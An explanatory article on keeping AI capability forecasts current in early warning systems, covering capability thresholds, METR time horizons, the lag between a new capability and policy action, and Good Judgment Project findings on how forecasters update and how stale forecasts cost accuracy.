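# Keeping AI capability forecasts up to date in early warning systems

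## What a capability warning system is and where delay enters

An early warning system for AI capabilities is a set of arrangements for noticing when AI models are close to being able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for starting precautions before they can. Different organisations usually run its parts. Evaluators test existing models, and forecasters estimate how likely later models are to have particular capabilities. Someone collects the test results and forecasts on a dashboard or in a regular report, and developers or governments promise in advance what they will do if the results reach a certain level.

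That level is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or government has said more safeguards are needed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places it where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools people already have. Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives as a practical reason for governments to set thresholds on capabilities instead of on risk itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, and these commonly include capability thresholds.

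The trigger for a promised action is the condition, measured or forecast, that sets it off, and the lead time is how long the action then takes to put in place. In an if-then commitment ("if a model can do X, we will do Y"), the trigger is normally a test result, so *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes evaluations under such commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts. A tripwire is enough if the developer can hold the model back until the safeguards are ready, but not if people are already using the model or if the precaution is the responsibility of someone with no control over it, such as a health ministry.

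Evaluators try to gain time by testing for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how a dangerous capability may follow its precursor before the next test, or may appear without the expected precursor at all. Forecasts are meant to help with this problem, but acting on them early is also risky. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

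### Forecasts, scores and aggregates

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a question that will have a definite answer, such as whether any public model will pass a certain hacking test by 31 December. The forecaster can change the number until the question closes. Her latest number is her standing forecast, and it counts as current until she changes it, withdraws it or lets it expire.

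The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Some tournament papers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles the scale, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18.

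Under the usual scoring rules, an old forecast keeps counting until the forecaster replaces it. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters received a score for each day a question was open, and if a forecaster entered nothing that day, the organisers carried over her last forecast.

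An aggregate is one probability computed from many people's standing forecasts. If one person says 40% and another says 10%, the simple average is 25%. More elaborate methods give extra weight to people with good track records. A prediction poll asks people for probabilities and combines them into an aggregate. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. When a contract paying $1 costs $0.30, the market's probability is about 30%.

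The two respond differently when only a few people are paying attention. In the tournament's markets with an automated trading partner, a purchase of 100 shares in a new yes-or-no contract paying $100 moved the price from $50 to $59.87. Compare a poll of ten people who all stand at 50%. If one of them reads the news and goes to 90%, the average rises to 54%. So one alert trader can refresh a market price, while a poll average needs many people to revise. (A market can go out of date as well. Its number is the last price, and if nobody trades, the last price may be old.)

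Neither markets nor polls are clearly more accurate. In the randomised experiment in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, market prices beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts, but polls were more accurate than markets when the researchers combined the forecasts with better statistical methods. Atanasov and colleagues later found a statistical tie on 136 questions, where the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of system. On the doubled scale, ordinary crowds scored 0.215 in markets and 0.203 in polls, while small groups of proven forecasters scored 0.173 in markets and 0.156 in polls.

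### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of AI capability now refer to the time horizon, a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and paid skilled people to attempt most of them against the clock. The shortest took seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script). One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Then they ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

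p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each agent. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a β that matches this, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and about 23% of eight-hour ones.

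A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people behind these times to new hires or freelancers with little context, not to employees who know the project. The tasks are also limited to ones a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

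In the original paper, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks added. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

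The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any one model. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor corresponds to a little over four months of progress. The date when models will reach a threshold set in hours is therefore uncertain even if everyone agrees on the trend.

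Extrapolation is also difficult because task difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### From a new capability to an action

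Suppose a developer's newest model becomes able to pass the hacking test. A government has promised to tighten the defences of its hospitals and power grid once forecasters see at least a 60% chance that a public model will pass the test by the end of the year. The dates below are invented.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists inside the company | 11 January | – | 0 |
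| The company releases the model | 12 April | 91 | 91 |
| An outside evaluator finishes testing it | 3 May | 21 | 112 |
| The evaluator publishes the result | 10 May | 7 | 119 |
| The more active forecasters have revised | 24 May | 14 | 133 |
| The aggregate reaches 60% | 14 June | 21 | 154 |
| Officials decide to act | 28 June | 14 | 168 |

The update lag is the time between an event that should change a forecast and the change in the number that decision makers see. Here it is 154 days, or 63 days if counted from the release, which is the first thing most outsiders could have noticed. The forecasters and the aggregate account for 35 days of the lag.

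Three months inside the company is a reasonable assumption. OpenAI reported six months of safety work and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 researchers in that study who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public deployment. If companies do keep these models internal, the chain may never get past its first step. The public learns what a model can do at or shortly after release, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds it unclear whether companies assess their internal systems in the same way.

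Testing takes time even when it goes well. METR says a time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Because its capacity is limited, it reports some results late and does not evaluate some models. The table allows one week for waiting and two weeks for the evaluation.

The aggregate moves slowly mostly because it averages revised forecasts with ones that haven't been revised yet. Suppose 20 forecasters are all at 30% before the result, and each would move to 80% after seeing it. The average is 50% after eight have revised and reaches 60% only when the twelfth does. The trigger therefore depends on people who rarely check the question, and they tend to be less accurate than forecasters who update often.

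The lead time then begins. If the new defences take 90 days to put in place, they are ready on 26 September, 258 days after the capability appeared. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon would have grown about fivefold over those 258 days. The delay is longer if an organisation reviews its forecasts only once a year, because a new development then waits six months on average for the next review. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

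The main reason to have a forecast is that it can get ahead of this chain. If the forecasters had seen in January where the trend was going, the aggregate could have been at 60% before the company released anything. They could also have revised on the day of the release, based on the developer's own test results, 28 days before the evaluator published. The lag in the table occurs when forecasters wait for a published measurement, and a forecast that only follows published measurements adds little to a tripwire.

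### Three faults that look alike on a chart

In this example, the evidence by 1 June supports a forecast of 80%. Three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Carla, all forecast 40%, so their lines on a chart end at the same point.

Ana made her first forecast on 20 May, but she misread the evaluator's result, so her forecast was wrong when she made it. Ben entered 40% in January, when that was a fair reading of the evidence, and has not looked since. His forecast is stale, which means that it still stands but its author would change it if they reviewed it with today's information. Carla forecast 20% in January and raised her forecast to 40% in May after studying the result. This is underreaction, because she moved in the right direction but by less than the evidence warranted.

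A reminder would probably fix Ben's forecast, but it would do little for Carla, who has already looked, or for Ana, who needs to understand the test better. Someone running the dashboard can tell these three cases apart only by keeping each forecast's history and comparing it with what the forecaster could have known at the time.

The usual statistics on updating do not settle it either. Update frequency is the number of different forecasts a person makes per question, and update magnitude is the average size of the change between them. Carla has made two forecasts, 20 percentage points apart. Ana and Ben have made one each, so these measures do not distinguish them.

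A forecast's age is a poor measure of whether it is stale. Suppose a fourth forecaster, Dev, entered 80% in January on a hunch and reviews it on 1 June. That review is a refresh, whether or not he changes the number. If he enters 80% again, that is a confirmation, which the forecasting platform Metaculus calls reaffirming. A system that records only changes would show his forecast as almost five months old, even though he had just checked it.

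With real forecasts, it is harder to tell whether they were stale or wrong from the start. On 14 January 2026 Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Her median was already above the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. METR added its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and on 5 March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The January forecast was therefore stale for perhaps two weeks, a short time compared with the delays in the table above. It is less clear whether the forecast was also wrong when she made it, since she had used the trend and allowed for a faster one. But the word "again" in her title suggests that she had guessed too low before, and staleness cannot explain why fresh forecasts keep coming out low. The November figure of about a working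 week is close to the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

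## What forecasting tournaments found about frequent, small updates

Most of the evidence on how good forecasters revise their forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The team recruited thousands of volunteers for the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015 and beat four other university groups. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attributed the win to training, teams and markets that rewarded careful thinking, better ways of combining forecasts, and moving the best volunteers into elite teams of "superforecasters".

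The project kept every forecast, so researchers could later study how the volunteers revised them. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covered all four seasons of the tournament, each nine or ten months long, and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. For anyone who maintains a forecast, "update often" is reasonable advice, with some limits, but "make small updates" is not.

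### The data and the measures

The main analysis covers 515 volunteers who worked alone and could not see each other's forecasts. They answered 481 questions in total, mostly about world politics and economics, such as whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 flu in 2012. Half the questions were open for 81 days or less. The average volunteer answered 113 questions and changed their forecast at least once on 43 of them.

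The analysis included only volunteers who had changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. This leaves out people who forecast once and never come back, the main source of stale forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues lowered the requirement to two questions, which brought in 832 people, the link between update frequency and accuracy was nearly as strong, but the link between update size and accuracy was about 40% weaker.

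The researchers measured update frequency, update magnitude and confirmation rate. In an example from their paper, a forecaster starts at 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and finally drops to 9%. Her update frequency is 3, because the first forecast counts and the confirmation does not. Her update magnitude is the average of 20 and 36 percentage points, or 28. One of her four entries was a confirmation, so her confirmation rate is 25%. The data don't include refreshes in which a forecaster looks at the question and leaves without entering anything.

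Accuracy is measured on the doubled Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The daily scoring counted each forecast until it was updated, just as a dashboard keeps showing the latest forecast, so the scores fairly measure the accuracy of what a dashboard's readers would have seen. Because volunteers chose which questions to answer, the researchers also compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

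They then split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. Without the split, the whole correlation could have come from mistakes that affected both measures. For example, someone who starts at 10% and has to jump to 90% when the event becomes obvious gets a large step and a bad score on the same question. The split let the researchers check whether people who take large steps on some questions do badly on others.

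These habits were very stable. Update frequency on one half of a person's questions correlated at 0.98 with frequency on the other half, and update magnitude correlated at 0.79. Accuracy was less stable, at 0.75.

### Who scored best

Atanasov and colleagues divided the volunteers at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median step (19 percentage points).

| Updating habit | People | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
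|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

On the ordinary Brier scale, the best and worst scores here are 0.146 and 0.216. The last two columns break the table's scores down into calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is low when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is high when a forecaster gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Each score in the table equals calibration error minus discrimination plus 0.583, which is the uncertainty in the questions themselves and is the same for every group. Discrimination accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140 gap between the top and bottom rows of the table, so the small, frequent updaters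 did better mostly because they were better at telling which events would happen.

How often forecasters update and how far they move each time are largely separate habits. Those who updated more often tended to make smaller updates, but the correlation was only −0.26. Frequent updates and small updates were each associated with greater accuracy when the researchers held the other constant. Their model predicts a score of 0.36 for an untrained volunteer with average habits, where lower is better. The predicted score is 0.39 if she makes 1.1 forecasts per question and 0.33 if she makes 2.8. Reducing her average update from 31 points to 10 lowers the predicted score by the same amount.

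Both links weakened when the researchers added each person's past accuracy to the model. The coefficient for update frequency fell by about half, and the one for update magnitude fell by about three quarters. Updating habits are therefore most useful for judging forecasters whose questions have not resolved yet, as is common when the questions are about AI models several years ahead.

In an earlier paper from the same project, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers over the first two seasons. Those who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate. The number of forecasts per question correlated at −0.49 with Brier score, where lower is better, a stronger link than for intelligence, political knowledge, training or working in a team. The volunteers averaged only 1.58 forecasts per question, so many of them rarely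 revised a forecast.

### First forecasts and last forecasts

*Small steps to accuracy* scored each person's first and last forecasts on a question separately, which produced its most useful result for keeping forecasts current. The numbers below show how much the score changes, in standard deviations, when a habit increases by one standard deviation. Negative numbers mean better accuracy.

| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
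|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 0.007 | −0.181 |
| Update magnitude | 0.121 | 0.044 |
| Confirmation rate | 0.030 | 0.045 |

Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate, and update frequency was the best predictor of accuracy at that point. Mellers and colleagues had likewise found that the link between updating and accuracy disappeared when they scored only first forecasts and grew stronger when they scored only last ones.

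Forecasters who made small updates were already more accurate at the start of a question. Their lead shrank as the question went on, and in the last third of its life, update size had no relation to accuracy (coefficient of −0.001).

One reason frequent updaters finish ahead is that their last forecasts usually come later than other people's, when more is known. This makes it harder for researchers to compare people's judgement, but a dashboard operator wants forecasters to keep revising as more becomes known.

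The researchers also modelled individual forecasts, and the results suggest that timing matters much more than the number of revisions. A forecast made just before a question closed scored 0.73 standard deviations better than one made when it opened, while each further step in a person's own sequence of forecasts added only about 0.01. Part of the timing effect arises because questions get easier for everyone as the deadline approaches. Still, someone who looked at a question once, yesterday, is probably better placed than someone who looked four times in the spring, which is one reason to give recent forecasts more weight in an aggregate.

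Frequent updaters still had an advantage of about 0.1 standard deviations when the model controlled for timing and order, so frequent updating also seems to be a sign of skill or care.

### Why "make small updates" is the wrong lesson

Suppose two people forecast an event that does happen. Erin starts at 70%, moves to 75% and finishes at 80%. Farid starts at 20% and jumps to 80% when he reads an important report. Farid will have the worse average score, and a study like this one will record him as someone who takes large steps. But his average is worse because he started too low. The jump improved his score from 1.28 to 0.08 on the doubled scale. If he had moved only half as far, he would have finished at 50% with a score of 0.5.

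Atanasov and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They kept each person's first forecast, shrank or enlarged all the later updates by up to 30%, and scored the resulting forecasts. In the example with forecasts of 25%, 45% and 9%, shrinking the updates by 30% gives 25%, 39% and 13.8%, while enlarging them by 30% gives 25%, 51% and 4.2%.

Smaller steps made scores worse by up to 4%, while steps 20 to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3% on average. Larger steps would have improved the final scores of 65% of participants, and smaller steps would have improved those of 25%. The other 10% would not have gained from any of the changes. Even participants who already took small steps would have scored slightly better with larger ones.

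These improvements are tiny compared with the differences between people. Forecasters who made small updates scored 0.22 on average, against 0.29 for those who made large ones. An organiser could therefore improve accuracy considerably by choosing people who make small updates, but would reduce it by telling everyone to make them.

The simulation suggests that forecasters underreacted slightly, although a separate test, which compared how far forecasts moved with how uncertain they were at the start, found too much movement on average. The simulation also cannot show which updates were too small. Nobody knows what the right probability was on a given day, so the researchers could only use the outcomes to judge the updates as a group.

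People who often confirmed their forecasts by re-entering the same number were slightly less accurate, which is weak evidence against reviewing forecasts that turn out not to need changing. The predicted score worsens only from 0.35 for someone with a confirmation rate of 1% to 0.37 for someone at 37%. The simple correlation between confirming and accuracy is close to zero. The link appears only after allowing for how often people update, because those who update often also confirm often. When the researchers also took intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness into account, the link was no longer distinguishable from zero.

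The comparison is also between people, so we can't infer from it whether a forecast that someone has just confirmed is better or worse than one that nobody has checked. Discouraging confirmations on these grounds would be a mistake, because they are how a dashboard's operator learns that somebody has looked at the forecast. A forecaster who repeatedly confirms a forecast while the evidence is changing does deserve attention.

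### What an hour of training changed

None of these studies randomly assigned people to update more or less often. The closest the project came to an experiment on updating was randomly assigning about half the volunteers to receive training.

The training took about an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average conflicting sources, and to revise their forecasts when new information arrived. Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that it never told them to make smaller updates. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with the control group over the four years.

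Training also seems to have changed how volunteers updated their forecasts. Trained volunteers made 2.2 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the others, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.075). Their average update was 19 points instead of 22, and the evidence for that difference is stronger (p = 0.012).

Atanasov and colleagues then estimated how much of the accuracy gain from training came through these changes. They attributed 29% of it to smaller steps (95% interval 9% to 55%) and 17% to more frequent updates (95% interval just below zero to 35%). Confirmations accounted for less than 1%. The first two shares come from separate models and probably overlap, so they should not be added. Even without any overlap, more than half of the gain would have come from something other than updating.

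The 29% also needs careful interpretation, because people were randomly assigned to training but chose the size of their own updates. If training improved their first forecasts, their later updates would have been smaller because they had less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and it fits the results for first and last forecasts. An organiser who wants the same benefit should teach people about base rates and how to combine sources, without trying to change the size of their updates.

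Training improved accuracy again in a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Organisers gave a random group about 30 minutes of training, while a control group read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that the trained group, which had not been ahead beforehand, was then more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations. People who saw an animated version of the material did better than those who saw a static one, and made slightly more forecasts per question.

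### Effort, and how much updating is enough

The main doubt about update frequency is that it may only reflect effort. Frequent updaters logged in more often, answered more questions and clicked on more news links. They also knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. In the Scientific American article, Atanasov compares frequent updaters to the tortoise in Aesop's fable and forecasters who made small updates to the hare, because the second group was unusually accurate from the beginning without working especially hard.

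Statistical controls do little to separate the effect of frequent updating from the effect of effort. When Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and time spent on each question, updating frequency was still by far the strongest predictor of accuracy. But they treat updating as a sign of effort and engagement, and they had no independent measure of how much people read between forecasts.

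If frequent updaters do well because they read the news and then change their forecasts, reminders to update will help only if they get people to read it. A platform that rewarded the number of updates would probably get many trivial changes, such as from 40% to 41%. The tournament volunteers received a gift certificate worth $150 or $250 for answering at least 25 questions in a season, with nothing extra for accuracy or revisions, so those who kept updating presumably did so out of interest.

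More updating can also help only up to a point. The average volunteer made 2.0 forecasts per question, or one revision. Questions were open for more than three months on average, so going from one revision to several is a large change, and the main results are about differences of that size.

Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, already updated often and in small steps. Working in teams of 12 to 15 after their promotion, they made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time, compared with 20 points for the main group. Among 175 of them, the link between update frequency and overall accuracy was about a third weaker than in the main group and was not statistically significant. The smaller sample explains most of the loss of significance, but Atanasov and colleagues also suspect diminishing returns, and say that further revisions could eventually reduce accuracy.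 The link between smaller updates and accuracy was as strong as in the main group. This evidence doesn't show whether a good forecaster should review a question weekly or daily.

AI forecasting agents show a similar levelling off when they revise repeatedly within one research session. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), one agent's average Brier score on 229 questions improved by a fifth between its first and last recorded beliefs, but changed little in the final quarter of the session. The agent improved by doing more research at one point in time, so these gains do not measure how well it would respond to news a month later.

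Later papers on updating habits mostly rely on the same data. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report correlations with the Brier score of −0.32 for update frequency and 0.45 for update magnitude, but they used the same 515 people, so their result is not an independent replication. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) lists update frequency and magnitude among the best predictors of accuracy other than past accuracy, citing Atanasov and Himmelstein.

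Atanasov and Himmelstein found a stronger early signal of skill in how close a person's forecasts were to the crowd's, which correlated with accuracy at 0.60. But choosing people for a warning system this way would be risky, because when most of the crowd's forecasts are stale, the first person to revise correctly is also the furthest from the consensus.

### When the news comes in jumps

The situations covered by tournament questions usually changed slowly, through developments such as new economic figures or shifts in public mood. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in settings where large shifts are more common. Their examples are professional sports, where a single event can change a season, and drug trials, where data become public in a few very informative steps. AI capabilities are more like drug trials, because there may be little to learn about a particular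 threshold between releases, and then a developer publishes a model and its test results on the same day.

In the hacking-test example from the previous section, the evaluator's result justified moving the forecast from 30% to 80%. A forecaster who moved 11 points a week, the average step for a superforecaster, would need five updates to get there and would finish four weeks after the first. Her record would show frequent, small updates, but she would pass the government's 60% trigger only on the third, adding two weeks to the update lag.

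A real superforecaster would presumably not behave like this. The average update of 11 points comes from questions where 11 points was often about right, and nothing in the data suggests that superforecasters updated too little when the news was big. An organiser could mistake the average for a rule about how far to move a forecast.

Atanasov and colleagues doubt that sudden political change would have altered their findings. The tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis, and they say the pattern also held on questions where something changed. Their breakdown supports this better for frequent updates than for small ones. In 73% of the questions they could classify, timing mattered and the event did not happen. On the remaining questions, the coefficient for frequency shrank only slightly, from −0.053 to −0.045, but the coefficient for magnitude fell from 0.087 to 0.028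 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate is rough because only 165 people had answered enough of these questions, but it gives little reason to expect small updates to distinguish good forecasters when things do change.

One likely reason is that when a question has a deadline and nothing happens, lowering the forecast in small steps improves the score. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in any month, the chance that it happens within a year is 46% at the start of January. If it hasn't happened after nine months, the chance that it happens by the end of the year is down to 14%. A forecaster who lowers her number a little every month will have made frequent, small updates and earned a good score, even though she has learned nothing but the date. If the event then happens, the same habit makes her forecasts less accurate. In a field where models keep passing thresholds,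 fewer questions will probably end with nothing having happened.

Many AI forecasts also start from a fitted trend, such as the growth in METR's time horizons, which a person then adjusts. Atanasov and colleagues cite research on supply-chain planning in which experts' small adjustments made a statistical model's forecasts worse, while larger adjustments improved them. They suggest that people are better at judging how far to trust their own earlier reasoning than how far to trust a model, and that experts made some of the small adjustments mainly to show they were paying attention.

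For AI questions, the reason to update often is to review forecasts soon after something has happened. One review on the day after a release is more useful than five in a quiet month. Choosing forecasters by the size of their updates works poorly here, because if smaller updates count as better, someone who correctly moves from 30% to 80% after a release will rank below someone who moves from 30% to 41% and stops.

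## Estimating the cost of leaving a forecast unchanged

A forecast can go stale because time passes or because news arrives. Time alone is enough if the question has a deadline, as with the earlier event that had a 5% chance of happening in any month. The same calculation works from any starting forecast if the rate is constant. Suppose that on 1 January an event has a 40% chance of happening by the end of the year. If it hasn't happened after some months, the forecast for the rest of the year should be:

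1 − 0.6^r

Here r is the share of the year remaining, and 0.6 is the chance of getting through the whole year without the event. The forecast should be about 22.5% after six months and 12% after nine. A forecast of 40% entered in January and left unchanged is 28 points too high by October, even though there has been no news.

The constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI. If the rate rises steadily from zero over the year, as it might when models approach a threshold, the forecast should still be 32% after six months and 20% after nine. If the whole 40% depends on a model that a company plans to release in November, the forecast should stay at 40% until then. A dashboard therefore can't correct for passing time with one formula. Its operator needs to know when the forecasters expected the event to happen, as well as how likely they thought it was.

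### Forecasts that already allow for the news

If a forecaster is using all her information, today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's forecast, because it already allows for what tomorrow's news might be. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

Suppose a forecaster's probability is 40% and she is waiting for an evaluator's result. She sees a 40% chance of a strong result, which would raise her forecast to 70%, and a 60% chance of a weak one, which would lower it to 20%. The average is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, so her current forecast is consistent with what she expects from the evaluation. If the average were 50%, she would have reason to move to 50% before seeing the result.

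The steady decline in the constant-rate example is not an exception, because the forecast declines only if the event doesn't happen. In January there is a 22.5% chance that the event happens within six months, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 77.5% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the forecast to 22.5%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is again 40%.

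*Forecasting* (2020) explains a similar standard from economics, that a forecast cannot be optimal if its errors are systematically related to information available when it was made. Tests for underreaction are based on this principle.

### The expected extra Brier score

Call the old forecast s, and call the probability that today's information supports q. The event will happen with probability q, so the expected Brier score of the old forecast is:

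q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = q(1 − q) + (s − q)²

A forecaster who instead enters q, the fully informed current forecast, gets an expected score of q(1 − q), which reflects the uncertainty that remains given today's information. Keeping the old forecast s makes the expected score worse by (s − q)². Nobody knows what q will be before the news arrives, so the expected loss from leaving the forecast unchanged is the average of (s − q)² over everything the news might be.

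Suppose a dashboard shows 40% when 70% is warranted. The displayed forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30, while a forecast of 70% has one of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Leaving the forecast unchanged therefore worsens the expected score by 0.09, which is more than the 0.07 difference between the best and worst groups of updaters in the geopolitical tournament. A forecast that is 10 points out worsens it by 0.01, a ninth as much, so small errors hardly matter.

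The forecaster waiting for the evaluator can work out her expected squared error in advance. If she never looks at the result, her forecast will be off by 30 percentage points with probability 0.4 and by 20 points with probability 0.6, so her expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06.

All this assumes that q is right, meaning that events given 70% on the same information happen 70% of the time. In practice, a reviewer may choose the wrong probability. If she raises a forecast from 40% to 90% when 70% is warranted, the cost falls from 0.09 to 0.04. If she raises it to 100%, the cost stays at 0.09.

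The loss of accuracy from leaving a forecast unchanged is an average over many questions. If the well-informed forecast of 70% is right, the stale forecast of 40% will still score better three times in ten, because when the event doesn't happen, the stale forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the well-informed one gets 0.49 (lower is better).

For a warning system, the Brier score can be a poor measure of harm. The government in the hacking-test example acts at 60%. Leaving the forecast at 55% when it should be 65% raises the expected score by only 0.01, but it delays the defences of every hospital in the country. If the forecast stays at 5% when it should be 35%, the expected score rises by 0.09 but nothing is delayed, because both figures are below the threshold. Averaging daily scores can also make a short delay look harmless. A forecast that is 30 points off for ten days of a 100-day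 question adds only 0.009 to the expected average, even if officials had to decide during those ten days.

### Why age is a poor guide to cost

By the martingale property, moves in the fully informed forecast can't be predicted from earlier moves. If the old forecast was sound when its author made it, its expected squared distance from the fully informed forecast is therefore the sum of the expected squares of the moves since then. A day without relevant information adds nothing to this sum, and a day with a major release may add a lot.

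A forecast's age is a fair proxy for the cost of leaving it unchanged only where news arrives at a steady pace, which matters when choosing how often to review forecasts. For example, a six-month-old forecast on a question where the informed forecast moves about 2 percentage points a month, up or down, has an expected cost of 6 × 0.02² = 0.0024. A day-old forecast entered just before a release that moves the informed forecast by 25 points has a cost of 0.25² = 0.0625, about 26 times as much.

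The expected loss from leaving a forecast unchanged also has an upper limit. Over the whole life of a question, the expected squares of the forecast's changes add up to s(1 − s), where s is the starting forecast. This limit is 0.24 for a forecast that starts at 40% and about 0.03 for one that starts at 3%, so neglecting the 3% forecast does much less harm on average. The lower limit is not reassuring if the 3% was wrong from the start, because the calculation leaves out that error.

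### Accuracy and the time left on a question

One might estimate how much accuracy a forecast loses by going stale by checking how much the accuracy of past forecasts falls as the time before resolution grows. The blogger niplav tried this in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, using about 48,000 readings of Metaculus's community forecast and 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions. Half the forecasts on each site came within about four months of resolution.

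With all the forecasts pooled, time left had almost no relation to the Brier score. The correlation was 0.02 on Metaculus, where earlier forecasts did very slightly worse, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where they did very slightly better. On Metaculus, an extra year added only about 0.005 to the score. When niplav averaged the scores for each question, questions that stayed open longer did slightly better on PredictionBook (−0.05), but there was no detectable relationship on Metaculus (−0.01).

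Pooled scores can understate how much better new forecasts are than old ones, because people ask different questions about the distant future, and some of those are easier. For example, imagined forecasts of a country's population might score 0.04 three years ahead and 0.01 in the final week, where lower is better, while forecasts of a close election score 0.25 a month ahead and 0.16 in the final week. Later forecasts are better on both questions, but in the pooled data, the population forecast made three years ahead beats both election forecasts. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

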